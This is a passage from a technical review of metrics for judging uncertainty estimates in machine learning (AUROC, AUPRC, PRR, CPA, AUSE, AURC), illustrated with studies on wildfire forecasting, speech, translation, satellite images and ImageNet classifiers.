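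The AUPRC of 0.889 is only slightly above its chance level of about 0.85. The chance level depends on the positive class, which the researchers don't name. It must be correct forecasts, which makes the chance level equal to the accuracy. If errors were the positives, the chance level would be 0.15, and the highest AUPRC possible with an AUROC of 0.658 would be about 0.70. A score would reach that maximum by ranking 65.8% of the errors above every correct forecast and the rest below.

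The aleatoric-only network's score of 0.889 is only about a quarter of the way from chance (0.85) to a perfect 1, while the best model's 0.960 is almost three quarters of the way. Also reporting the AUPRC for errors would have made this difference easier to see.

The aleatoric-only network's AUPRC is low even for a network with an AUROC of 0.658. If the density curves for correct and wrong forecasts were both normal with the same spread, that AUROC would correspond to an AUPRC of about 0.91. The shortfall is consistent with the second peak in the density plot, because AUPRC is especially sensitive to mistakes among the most confident forecasts when correct forecasts are the positives.

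### Where the tests agree

All three tests favour the ensemble and the Bayesian network over dropout and the aleatoric-only network, but the choice between the top two is less clear. With about 615 mistakes, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the gap between 0.809 and 0.794 could easily be chance. The ensemble without the module, rather than the Bayesian network, has the largest fall in loss at 20%.

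The tests disagree about the two weaker models. The researchers thought dropout had the worst density plot, but its AUROC is clearly higher than that of the aleatoric-only network. The reason may be that the AUROC pools both classes. For dropout with the module, the pairs of wrong and right forecasts divide up as follows:

| Wrong forecast | Right forecast | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Correct non-fire | 38% |
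| False alarm | Correct non-fire | 32% |
| Missed fire | Fire found | 16% |
| False alarm | Fire found | 13% |

Dropout's failure to tell missed fires from found ones affects only 16% of the pairs. The largest group pairs missed fires with correctly predicted non-fires, and a score can order these correctly just by being higher for fires. A score that was always higher for fires but random within each class would have an AUROC of 0.62, even though it couldn't identify mistakes within either class. The same calculation gives only 0.54 for the Bayesian network with the module, because it misses fewer fires, so this effect can explain little of that network's AUROC of 0.809.

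The discard test and the AUROC also give different results for adding the aleatoric module to dropout. With the module, discarding 20% of the forecasts lowers the loss by 0.26 instead of 0.23, but the AUROC falls from 0.723 to 0.716. That drop in AUROC is well within the margin of error. Even a real drop would be compatible with the discard result, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes more than marginal ones and may also give large fires more weight.

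Each test still added information. The AUROC distinguished between models that all had a monotonicity fraction of 1.0. The density plots showed the failure on fires, which the pooled AUROC did not. The discard test showed which cases would be left out if people relied only on the confident forecasts, but only because the share of fires remaining was also plotted.

### The missing baseline

None of the three tests included the ordinary network. It produces no variance estimate, but its softmax confidence would have been the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to compute. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.809 comes from the Bayesian method. The researchers could also have computed the same score from the Bayesian network's averaged probabilities to check whether the variance adds anything.

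When both models were limited to forecasts with a confidence above 0.9, the Bayesian network's F1 was up to 5% higher than the ordinary network's. But the ordinary network was overconfident and gave many more of its forecasts a confidence close to 1, so its group probably included harder cases. Comparing the most confident half of each model's forecasts, for example, would have made the groups equal in size.

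The results from Canada make the omission more important. Xu and colleagues saved several versions of one network during a single training run and used them as an ensemble. Their aleatoric score is the average entropy of the versions' predictions, which is close to the plain confidence of an ordinary network. When they discarded only a small share of the forecasts, this score reduced the error faster than the epistemic score did. In the Mediterranean study, the aleatoric-only network performed worst, and the researchers concluded that epistemic uncertainty was crucial. However, they measured aleatoric uncertainty as the variance caused by random noise that the network learned to add, rather than as entropy. The poor result may therefore reflect that way of measuring uncertainty more than the lack of an epistemic part.

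The researchers also argue that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the score carry different information in difficult cases. For the Bayesian network, their rank correlation was 0.91 over the whole test set but −0.56 in the quarter with the highest total uncertainty. This is weak evidence because the total is the sum of the two parts. A case with a fairly low aleatoric part can get into the top quarter only if its epistemic part is high, and vice versa, so even two unrelated quantities would be negatively correlated there. Calculating a separate AUROC for each part would have been a more direct test.

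### Trusting only the forecasts below a cutoff

The researchers propose using the discard curve to set an uncertainty cutoff. The Bayesian network reaches an F1 of at least 85% once the most uncertain 20% of forecasts are discarded. A fire service that wants that score would use the uncertainty at that point as its cutoff and rely only on forecasts below it.

The cutoff does remove many mistakes. By the same reasoning as before, an F1 of 86% on the remaining 3,286 cases means at most about 356 mistakes, so the discarded fifth contains at least 259 of the 615, or 42%, compared with the 20% expected in a random fifth.

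But the discarded fifth also contains more than its share of fires. If it contained only a proportional share, discarding it would remove 274 fires and leave 1,095. With precision and recall both at 86%, the model would find about 940 of those, or 69% of all the fires in the test set, compared with 82% before the cutoff. If half of the discarded cases were fires, it would find 60%. F1 still rises because it is calculated without the discarded fires. A fire service should therefore ask what share of all fires the accepted forecasts identify, as well as their F1.

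The F1 of 85% also depends on the test set, in which a third of the cases are fires, and no cutoff chosen on that set guarantees the same F1 in daily use. The Bayesian network raises a false alarm on about 13% of non-fires. If that rate held across the whole region, with two million non-fires for each fire, there would be roughly 270,000 false alarms per fire and F1 would be close to zero. Many of those alarms would be for places that were dangerous but happened not to burn, so the forecasts could still be useful as danger ratings.

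Another suggestion is to set the cutoff at the median uncertainty of either the wrong or the correct forecasts. The first would miss half of the wrong forecasts, about 307 for the Bayesian network, while the second would flag half of the correct ones, about 1,750. In both cases, a new model would need a new cutoff, as with the sleep networks.

The researchers acknowledge that excluding uncertain forecasts could mean missing fires in vulnerable areas, and they recommend combining the forecasts with current environmental data or expert systems. Their maps suggest that it would be better to report the uncertainty alongside each forecast than to discard the uncertain ones. On the Greek island of Evia in August 2021, where a fire burned about 50,000 hectares, the Bayesian network forecast high danger with low uncertainty. Near Madrid in July 2022, where a fire burned 868 hectares, it forecast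 fairly low danger at the point of ignition, but with high uncertainty.

A strict cutoff would keep the Evia forecast and might well discard the one for Madrid. As with the storms around Taiwan, discarding a forecast helps only if a forecaster checks the area. For fires, it makes more sense to treat an uncertain forecast of low danger as a reason for extra attention. The researchers also advise more caution in such areas.

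## Translation, speech and satellite images: errors that come in degrees

A wildfire forecast is easy to mark right or wrong because a fire either starts or it doesn't. Translations are harder to mark because one may contain a single clumsy word while another may miss the meaning of the whole sentence. A land-cover map drawn from a satellite image may likewise be right for most pixels and wrong for the rest.

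Using AUROC on such outputs requires a cut-off between correct and incorrect, as it would for dewpoint forecasts. If any wrong word makes a transcript incorrect, a missing "the" counts as much as complete nonsense. The discard test needs no cut-off, but MF and DI are poor summaries of its curve. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that, like AUROC, use the whole ranking by uncertainty, but without a cut-off.

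### Correcting the rejected outputs

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) evaluated uncertainty estimates for translation and speech recognition with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which Malinin and others had developed from 2017 onwards. PRR is based on a curve that shows how a system's average error would fall if a human corrected its outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain. Corrected outputs have no error but stay in the average, whereas a discard test leaves them out. The curve therefore starts at the system's average error and ends at zero.

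Correcting an output can't raise the average error, so this curve falls even if the uncertainty score is random. What matters is how fast it falls. A random score gives a straight line on average, and a perfect one, which puts the largest errors first, gives the steepest possible fall. For the ten predictions from the earlier example, the error rates are:

| Predictions corrected | Example score | Random | Perfect |
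|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, the areas under the three curves are 0.085, 0.150 and 0.045. PRR is the area gained over random rejection, divided by the area a perfect ranking would gain:

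PRR = (0.150 − 0.085) / (0.150 − 0.045) = 0.62.

A perfect uncertainty score has a PRR of 1, a random one has a PRR of 0 on average, and a negative PRR means the score tends to be higher for better outputs.

### Why PRR adds nothing to AUROC for right-or-wrong labels

The exact PRR in the example is 13/21, the same as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties. For right-or-wrong labels, PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

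Suppose that w of n predictions are wrong and r are right. A wrong prediction adds 1/n to the error rate until the human corrects it. If it is k-th in line, it adds the full 1/n for k − 1 steps. Over the next step it adds half that on average, because a straight line joins the points. Each step is 1/n wide, so the prediction adds (k − ½)/n² to the area.

The k − 1 predictions ahead of it are a mixture of right and wrong ones. Over all the wrong predictions, the right ones ahead add up to D, the number of pairs in which the right prediction is the more uncertain. The wrong ones ahead add up to w(w − 1)/2, since each pair of wrong predictions counts once. Adding ½ for each wrong prediction gives

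area = (D + w²/2) / n².

For a perfect score D is 0. A random score misorders half of the wr pairs on average, so its D is wr/2. The w²/2 and n² cancel in the ratio, which leaves

PRR = (wr/2 − D) / (wr/2) = 1 − 2D/(wr).

AUROC is 1 − D/(wr), with ties counting half in D, so PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1.

A study that reports both PRR and AUROC for a classifier's mistakes therefore reports one result on two scales. Malinin and Gales cite an earlier source for PRR, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* by Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), which trains a single network to imitate an ensemble and tests how well it identifies misclassified images. PRR and AUROC can't rank methods differently on that task, where each prediction is either right or wrong, but they can when errors are graded.

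### Results for translation and speech

Malinin and Gales trained ten networks to translate English into German and ten to translate English into French, and tested each ensemble on 3,003 sentences from news articles. For speech recognition, they trained six networks on 960 hours of audiobooks. They tested these networks on an easy and a harder set of audiobook recordings, and on recorded meetings, which were unlike the training data.

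The error measure for speech was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The measure for translation was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

They compared several uncertainty scores, three of which appear below. The first is the negative log probability the ensemble gives its own output, averaged over the words. The second is the average entropy at each word. The third, reverse mutual information, is a new measure of disagreement within the ensemble.

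| Test set | Ensemble's performance | PRR (%), output probability | PRR (%), entropy | PRR (%), disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easy | 4.2% word errors | 65.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 11.3% word errors | 71.7 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Meetings | 50.4% word errors | 66.8 | 57.2 | 63.5 |
| English to German | BLEU 30.1 | 45.8 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| English to French | BLEU 46.5 | 39.0 | 25.9 | 32.4 |

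A simple baseline again did best: the output probability, the closest equivalent of the highest softmax probability in classification, came first on all five sets. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of words that the system didn't choose. Malinin and Gales think those probabilities are mostly irrelevant to the quality of the sentence it produced, especially in translation, where many different wordings may be good.

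All three scores had a much lower PRR for translation than for speech, probably partly because of BLEU. A good translation can share few words with the reference. If the ensemble is rightly confident about such a translation, the low BLEU lowers the uncertainty score's PRR. Malinin and Gales suggest that human ratings of translation quality would be a better but more expensive measure. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 45.8% and 100% is due to the uncertainty score.

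Another option is to break an output into pieces that are each either right or wrong. Malinin and Gales did this for transcripts, labelling each piece, usually a word or part of one. They got an AUPRC for errors of 36.3% on the easy audiobooks, where chance is 3.8%. They didn't try it for translation, because a correct word in an unexpected place would count as a mistake.

A high PRR also doesn't guarantee that correcting a few outputs will help much. In the ten-prediction example, a perfect score reduces the area under the random curve by 70%, so a PRR of 0.6 means a reduction of 42%. If errors were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect score would reduce the area by only a third, and a PRR of 0.6 would mean 20%. (This maximum reduction is the Gini coefficient of the errors, the same quantity that economists use for the inequality of incomes.)

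Real datasets also differ in this way. On the audiobooks, between 55% and 75% of the transcripts had a word error rate of at most 10%, and a few had a much higher rate, so a perfect uncertainty score could remove most of the error by discarding few transcripts. Translation quality varied more evenly, and even a perfect score was not much better than discarding at random.

The output probability also did badly at detecting input in the wrong language. When Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to the English-to-German system, it often copied them unchanged with high confidence. The output probability had an AUROC of 18.5% for detecting these sentences, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The disagreement score reached 79.6% when it took five candidate translations into account. A good PRR on ordinary sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will detect the wrong kind of input.

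### AUROC at every cut-off

The coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) solves the cut-off problem by using all the cut-offs. Gneiting and Walz (2019) define it in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* for any ordered outcome, such as how many days patients survive. They turn the outcome into a yes-or-no question at every cut-off, calculate the AUROC for each, and take a weighted average. If all n outcomes differ, a cut-off with c outcomes below it has a weight proportional to c(n − c), so the cut-offs near the middle count most.

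CPA is also the share of pairs in the right order, with each pair weighted by how many outcome levels apart its members are. With 100 different outcomes, a pair of the best and worst counts 99 times as much as a pair of neighbours. With two outcomes, CPA equals AUROC. If there are no ties, CPA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation calculated from ranks instead of values.

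A random score has a CPA of 0.5. Gneiting and Walz calculate that two normally distributed quantities have a CPA of 0.596 when their correlation is 0.2 and 0.893 when it is 0.8.

### Satellite images

*On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* uses CPA to test whether an uncertainty score learned on one kind of image works on another. The researchers added a small network on top of trained image classifiers and trained it on pairs of images to give the higher score to the image with the larger loss. They then applied the scores to new datasets without further training.

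For each image, the researchers found its nearest neighbour, the image that the network represents most similarly, and checked whether the two had the same labels. A satellite image can show forest, water and farmland at once, so the labels may match only partly. The table gives the smallest network's results under three definitions of a match. They trained and tested this network on BigEarthNet, a set of satellite images of Europe.

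| Definition of a match | Average match | CPA |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has at least one of the image's classes | 0.995 | 0.429 |
| Share of the image's classes that the neighbour has | 0.796 | 0.607 |
| The neighbour has all of the image's classes | 0.526 | 0.657 |

All three rows use the same images and uncertainty scores, but the CPA ranges from worse than chance to moderately good. The first row is the least reliable because only about 5 images in 1,000 fail under its definition. Only the second row is graded, and its CPA is about what a correlation of 0.2 would produce, so the uncertainty score ranks these images rather weakly.

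The scores transferred well between some kinds of satellite image. Scores learned on land in Europe worked about as well on pictures of the sea, and those learned on aerial images of France did best on forests in Chile and New Zealand. Merging the training labels into five broad classes did little harm. Training and testing on radar images instead of colour images also made little difference. Under the strictest definition of a match, the CPA was 0.665 for radar and 0.657 for colour.

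Uncertainty scores learned on ImageNet, which consists of ordinary photographs, did worse than chance on satellite images. The ImageNet networks still represented satellite images well enough to find neighbours that matched about as well as those found by networks trained on satellite images.

Resolution also affected how well the scores did. One pixel covers 10 metres in BigEarthNet and 20 centimetres in Flair, the French dataset. On Flair, scores learned from sharper versions of BigEarthNet did better than those learned from blurrier ones, but this reversed once the researchers shrank the Flair images by more than a factor of eight.

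The uncertainty scores do not identify unfamiliar images. They were higher on BigEarthNet, the dataset used to train the network, than on the new datasets, and lowest on the sea images, which differed most from the training data. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect noise such as cloud and snow rather than gaps in the network's training. CPA cannot detect this weakness because it only compares images within one dataset.

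The researchers also ran a discard test. They trained a separate network on each dataset's actual task, discarded images in 200 steps according to the transferred uncertainty scores, and measured that network's loss on the remaining images. With scores learned on satellite or aerial images, the loss generally fell as they discarded more.

Flair was the exception. Its task is to label every pixel, and the researchers first defined an image's loss as the average over its pixels. With this loss, the ImageNet score did best and the others failed, even the one learned on Flair itself. When the researchers used the loss of the worst pixel instead, the scores learned on satellite and aerial images gave a nearly ideal curve, while the ImageNet score failed.

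Their explanation is that one difficult corner can make an image uncertain without changing its average loss much. This is plausible, but they changed the measure after seeing the first result, so the second result is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the worst pixel in advance. The average loss is still the relevant measure for someone who wants to know how much of a map is wrong, and the transferred scores don't help predict it on Flair.

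### Sparsification error

Networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to an object, usually face a version of the discard test called sparsification, which uses the mean absolute error (MAE). From the resulting curve, researchers subtract the one for a perfect order, which removes the largest errors first. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two curves, divided by the overall error:

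AUSE = (1 / MAE) ∫ (MAE_score(α) − MAE_perfect(α)) dα,

where α is the share removed and runs from 0 to 1. Lower is better, and a perfect order scores 0. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, show that 0 is often out of reach. On artificial data with the same amount of noise everywhere, even the true distribution of the data had an AUSE of 0.592, because nothing can predict which points chance will push furthest from the average. When the noise varied with the input, the true distribution scored 0.231 and an ensemble of five networks 0.233. An AUSE therefore means little without a comparison on the same data.

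A model that describes the data badly can still have a nearly perfect AUSE. In another of their datasets, each outcome lay close to one of two values, with equal probability. The ensemble predicted the midpoint, which was usually wrong by half the distance between the two values. Its uncertainty closely matched that error, so its AUSE was 0.007, far better than the true distribution's 0.518. The ensemble's uncertainty did rank its errors well, but most of its predictions were values that almost never occurred.

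*Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) argues that a more accurate model can have a lower sparsification error even if its uncertainty doesn't correlate better with its mistakes. Dividing the sparsification error by the overall error removes this advantage when all the errors shrink by the same factor. When Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added noise to stereo camera images, the average error rose from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels, but AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099.

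The depth study prefers Spearman's correlation, while Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against it because it was close to zero in their experiments. It was close to zero even on the data with varying noise, where the low AUSE indicates that the score ranked errors fairly well. Those two results are hard to reconcile, so the case against Spearman's correlation is weak.

### How much one large error counts

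CPA and Spearman's correlation use only the order of the errors, whereas PRR and AUSE also use their size. The difference between CPA and PRR is easiest to see from covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise together. Rearranging the areas under the rejection curves gives

PRR = cov(error, rank by uncertainty) / cov(error, rank by error).

Gneiting and Walz prove that 2 × CPA − 1 has the same form, except that it uses each error's level instead of its size. The smallest error value that occurs has level 1, the next smallest has level 2, and so on.

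Suppose the ten predictions are transcripts, and the three with mistakes, numbers 1, 3 and 6, have an average word error rate of 40%. The average over all ten is then 12%, however the errors are distributed among the three. The table scales every measure so that a random score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Word error rates of transcripts 1, 3 and 6 | 2 × AUROC − 1 | 2 × CPA − 1 | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
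| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100%, 10%, 10% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 10%, 10%, 100% | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

When any mistake counts as an error, AUROC is the same in every row. PRR ranges from nearly perfect to nearly random depending on where the worst transcript falls, and CPA changes in the same direction but much less. PRR is the most informative of the three for a reviewer with time to correct five transcripts. Correcting the five most uncertain ones lowers the average word error rate from 12% to 1% in the second row, but only to 10% in the third.

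*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) makes a similar point about AUSE, which penalizes a misplaced large error more than Spearman's correlation does. The heavier penalty is useful if harm grows in proportion to the error, but it makes the result less stable. A test set of thousands of outputs may contain only a few very large errors, and the PRR then depends heavily on how those few happen to rank.

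Some large errors also come from the way error is measured. Word error rate has no upper limit, because a system can add words that nobody said. If a speaker says only "yes" and the transcript contains ten extra words, the word error rate is 1,000%, which counts as much in the average as a hundred transcripts with a rate of 10%. Capping each transcript's rate at 100% would prevent this, but it would change the PRR. A simple check is to recalculate the PRR without the ten largest errors. If a different uncertainty score then comes out best, the comparison depended on those ten outputs.

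## Comparing hundreds of image classifiers: AUROC or the area under the risk-coverage curve

Two classifiers usually differ in their predictions as well as their uncertainty scores, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's advice to test scores on the same classifier doesn't help someone choose between them. Many researchers compare AUROCs across classifiers anyway, as the wildfire study did with its seven models, but others have objected that such comparisons are meaningless.

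### How extra mistakes can raise the AUROC

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) object to comparing classifiers by their AUROC for detecting misclassifications. Which predictions are wrong depends on the classifier, so classifiers that make different mistakes pose different detection problems, and a higher AUROC may only mean that the problem is easier. They make an exception for many cases of out-of-distribution detection, because whether an image is unfamiliar doesn't depend on the classifier.

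Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, had already shown how misleading the comparison can be. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and imagined copies of it with extra mistakes. Each copy has the same confidence scores as the original and almost the same answers, but it misclassifies the least confident images that the original gets right. Whatever share of the 10,000 test images a user keeps, a copy makes at least as many mistakes as the original. The figures are percentages:

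| Extra mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC, errors positive | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

As the network gets worse, AUROC and AUPRC both improve. Only the area under the risk-coverage curve, in the last column, worsens with the network. Ding and colleagues warn that judging methods by AUROC and AUPRC implicitly encourages developers to sacrifice accuracy.

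The same thing happens with the ten predictions from the earlier example. Suppose the prediction with a score of 0.80, the most uncertain of the right ones, were wrong instead. Accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The prediction's three pairs with the wrong predictions, two of which were in the wrong order, are replaced by six pairs with the remaining right predictions, all in the correct order. That makes 22 correctly ordered pairs out of 24 instead of 17 out of 21, so the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.92.

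### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of predictions that a user keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other, so it is a discard curve drawn from right to left. These are the risks for the ten predictions, keeping the least uncertain ones first:

| Predictions kept | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
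| Original | 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| One extra mistake | 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.400 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is usually the average of these risks. If R_k is the error rate among the k most confident of N predictions, then

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k.

The extra mistake raises the AURC from 0.128 to 0.149, which correctly reflects the worse performance. The objection of Ashukha and colleagues doesn't apply to AURC, because the error rate among the accepted images means the same thing for every classifier tested on the same images. They recommend the accuracy-rejection curve. Accuracy is one minus risk, so the area under that curve is one minus the AURC.

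Papers calculate AURC in different ways, which matters when comparing their figures. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the average above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the curve, which runs from 1/N to 1. For the ten predictions, this gives 0.126 instead of 0.128, and leaving out the division gives 0.113. According to the Pap smear study, pooling the predictions of several separately calibrated networks can also give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the networks' own AURCs. When several predictions have the same score, Gogulapati uses the risk expected from a random order, so the order of the data file has no effect.

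Ding and colleagues had further reasons for preferring AURC. Each rejected case usually takes up resources, such as a doctor's time, and the coverage axis shows how many cases are rejected. AURC can also use any error measure that suits the task, as a discard test can. For outlining organs in scans, for example, the share of correct pixels is a poor guide to quality, so the error can be a measure designed for that task.

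They also prove that, for two models with the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. In that case, AUROC and AURC favor the same model. The proof doesn't cover curves that cross, and the two areas can then disagree even at equal accuracy.

### Excess AURC

AURC depends heavily on accuracy. Even an ideal ranking has some risk once the user keeps more predictions than there are right ones. Excess AURC (E-AURC) tries to isolate ranking quality by subtracting the AURC of an ideal ranking with the same number of mistakes. With an error rate of e and a large test set, that ideal value is

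e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

The table shows the exact values for the ten predictions. In the last column, the right predictions with scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 have become wrong.

| | Original | One extra mistake | Three extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.262 |
| Ideal AURC | 0.065 | 0.113 | 0.262 |
| Excess AURC | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0 |

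Excess AURC improves with each addition, just as AUROC does, and Ding and colleagues criticize it for this reason. In their experiment, it works out to about 0.33% for the original network and 0.30% for the copy with 300 extra mistakes.

Excess AURC doesn't isolate ranking quality either. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two hypothetical models that give every prediction the same confidence, so neither can rank its predictions. A measure of ranking alone should give both models the same value, but excess AURC is 0.318 for the one with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the one with 80%.

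### What 523 classifiers can show

Galil and colleagues nevertheless defend comparing AUROCs between models. They wanted to know which kinds of network are best at ranking their correct predictions above their mistakes, and with AURC they couldn't have told whether a better result came from better ranking or higher accuracy.

Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor could follow Model B's confident predictions without ever losing, whereas every prediction from Model A has a 5% chance of being wrong. The AUROC is 1 for Model B and 0.5 for Model A. Model A has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.05. They give 0.12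 for Model B, though the definition above gives 0.23.

Galil and colleagues also reply to Ding and colleagues that the copies are artificial, because a real network that changed its answer to an image would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence. They add that a copy with enough extra mistakes reaches an AUROC of 1, so its users know exactly which answers to trust, as with Model B. They consider this a real improvement that the AUROC should reflect.

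The first point is fair, but the second is weak. In the ten-prediction example, the version with three extra mistakes has four right predictions left, all with lower uncertainty than any wrong one. The same four are also right and least uncertain in the original. A user who keeps only those four gets the same answers from both versions, and one who keeps more gets fewer mistakes from the original. The perfect AUROC only makes the cut-off easier to find.

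Galil and colleagues' main evidence comes from 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, with the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.03. The classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. They conclude that AUROC doesn't unfairly favour less accurate models.

The correlation refutes one version of the worry, that networks get a high AUROC mainly by being inaccurate, because AUROC and accuracy would then have a clear negative correlation across so many networks. But it doesn't refute the argument that each network poses its own detection problem. Extra borderline mistakes could raise the AUROC of a less accurate network, while better training raises that of a more accurate one. These effects could cancel out on average and still make any single comparison misleading.

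The results for individual families of networks suggest that the average does hide opposing patterns:

| Family | Networks | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, trained with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, trained without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

In families as small as ResNeXt, a strong correlation could be due to chance, but that is unlikely for the ViT and XCiT groups. Among the XCiT networks trained without distillation (training a network to imitate another network's outputs), the more accurate ones tended to have a lower AUROC. This could be because their scores are worse or because their remaining mistakes are harder to detect, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

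The 523 networks also can't be used to test Ding and colleagues' warning about incentives, which concerned people who develop uncertainty methods and choose between them by AUROC. The networks' developers presumably aimed mostly for accuracy.

### When the curves cross

Galil and colleagues make a stronger case against AURC with two of the ImageNet networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its accuracy never exceeds 95%, however few images it classifies. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it classifies fewer than half of the images, so it is the better choice for someone who needs 95% accuracy, despite its worse AURC.

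For such cases they recommend measuring the largest coverage at which a network reaches the required accuracy. The best network could answer 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. Only vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, could answer more than 30% at that accuracy. The comparison is fair because all the networks must meet the same requirement.

Distillation improved AUROC more than any other training method the study examined. Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC too, whereas Kalita and Singh found no change on average. Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC on all 11 networks tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed with dropout, so the sets of mistakes were probably similar and the comparison is fairly safe. But the dropout score was entropy while the baseline score was the highest probability, so part of the decrease may come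 from that difference.

### FD-Shifts: one score for preventing and detecting mistakes

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for AURC because the goal is to avoid unnoticed mistakes. A developer can do that by making the classifier more accurate or by detecting more of its remaining mistakes, and many uncertainty methods affect both. Dropout, for example, changes the classifier's predictions as well as its uncertainty scores. Reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side shows both effects but leaves open how to weigh them, whereas AURC combines them in one number.

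The developers of ConfidNet, which uses a second network to estimate the probability of the true class, reported that it had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a better AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets.

Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares methods that come from several research fields and had rarely been tested against each other. It covers six image datasets and several kinds of distribution shift, including blurred or noisy images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for ordinary test images from four of the datasets. All the scores come from convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer.

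| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wildlife cameras | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.62 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 10.1 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 5.23 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 6.93 |
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 72.7 | 143 | 5.04 |
| DeepGamblers | 5.39 | 89.8 | 101 | 4.08 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 5.22 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 33.8 |

The last two methods train a network to output a confidence score with each answer. DeepGamblers does this by treating each prediction as a bet that the network can decline.

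None of the newer methods beat the softmax scores, with or without dropout, across the whole range of tests. Two of them were better on tissue slides but much worse on pictures from wildlife cameras. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did best when the new images came from a completely different dataset, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. They lost this advantage under subtler shifts. The result agrees with what Bernhardt and colleagues found on medical images and extends it to many more kinds of data.

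Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort comparisons between networks. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish values extremely close to 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 82% of the confidence scores were rounded to exactly 1, so they could no longer rank those predictions. The transformer's AUROC was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. Rounding hardly affected the convolutional network, whose AUROC was 0.937 with both. It therefore made the transformer look much worse than the convolutional network at ranking its mistakes, when it was actually slightly better. Rounding affected AURC too, so switching to that measure doesn't solve the problem.

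### How much a confident mistake counts

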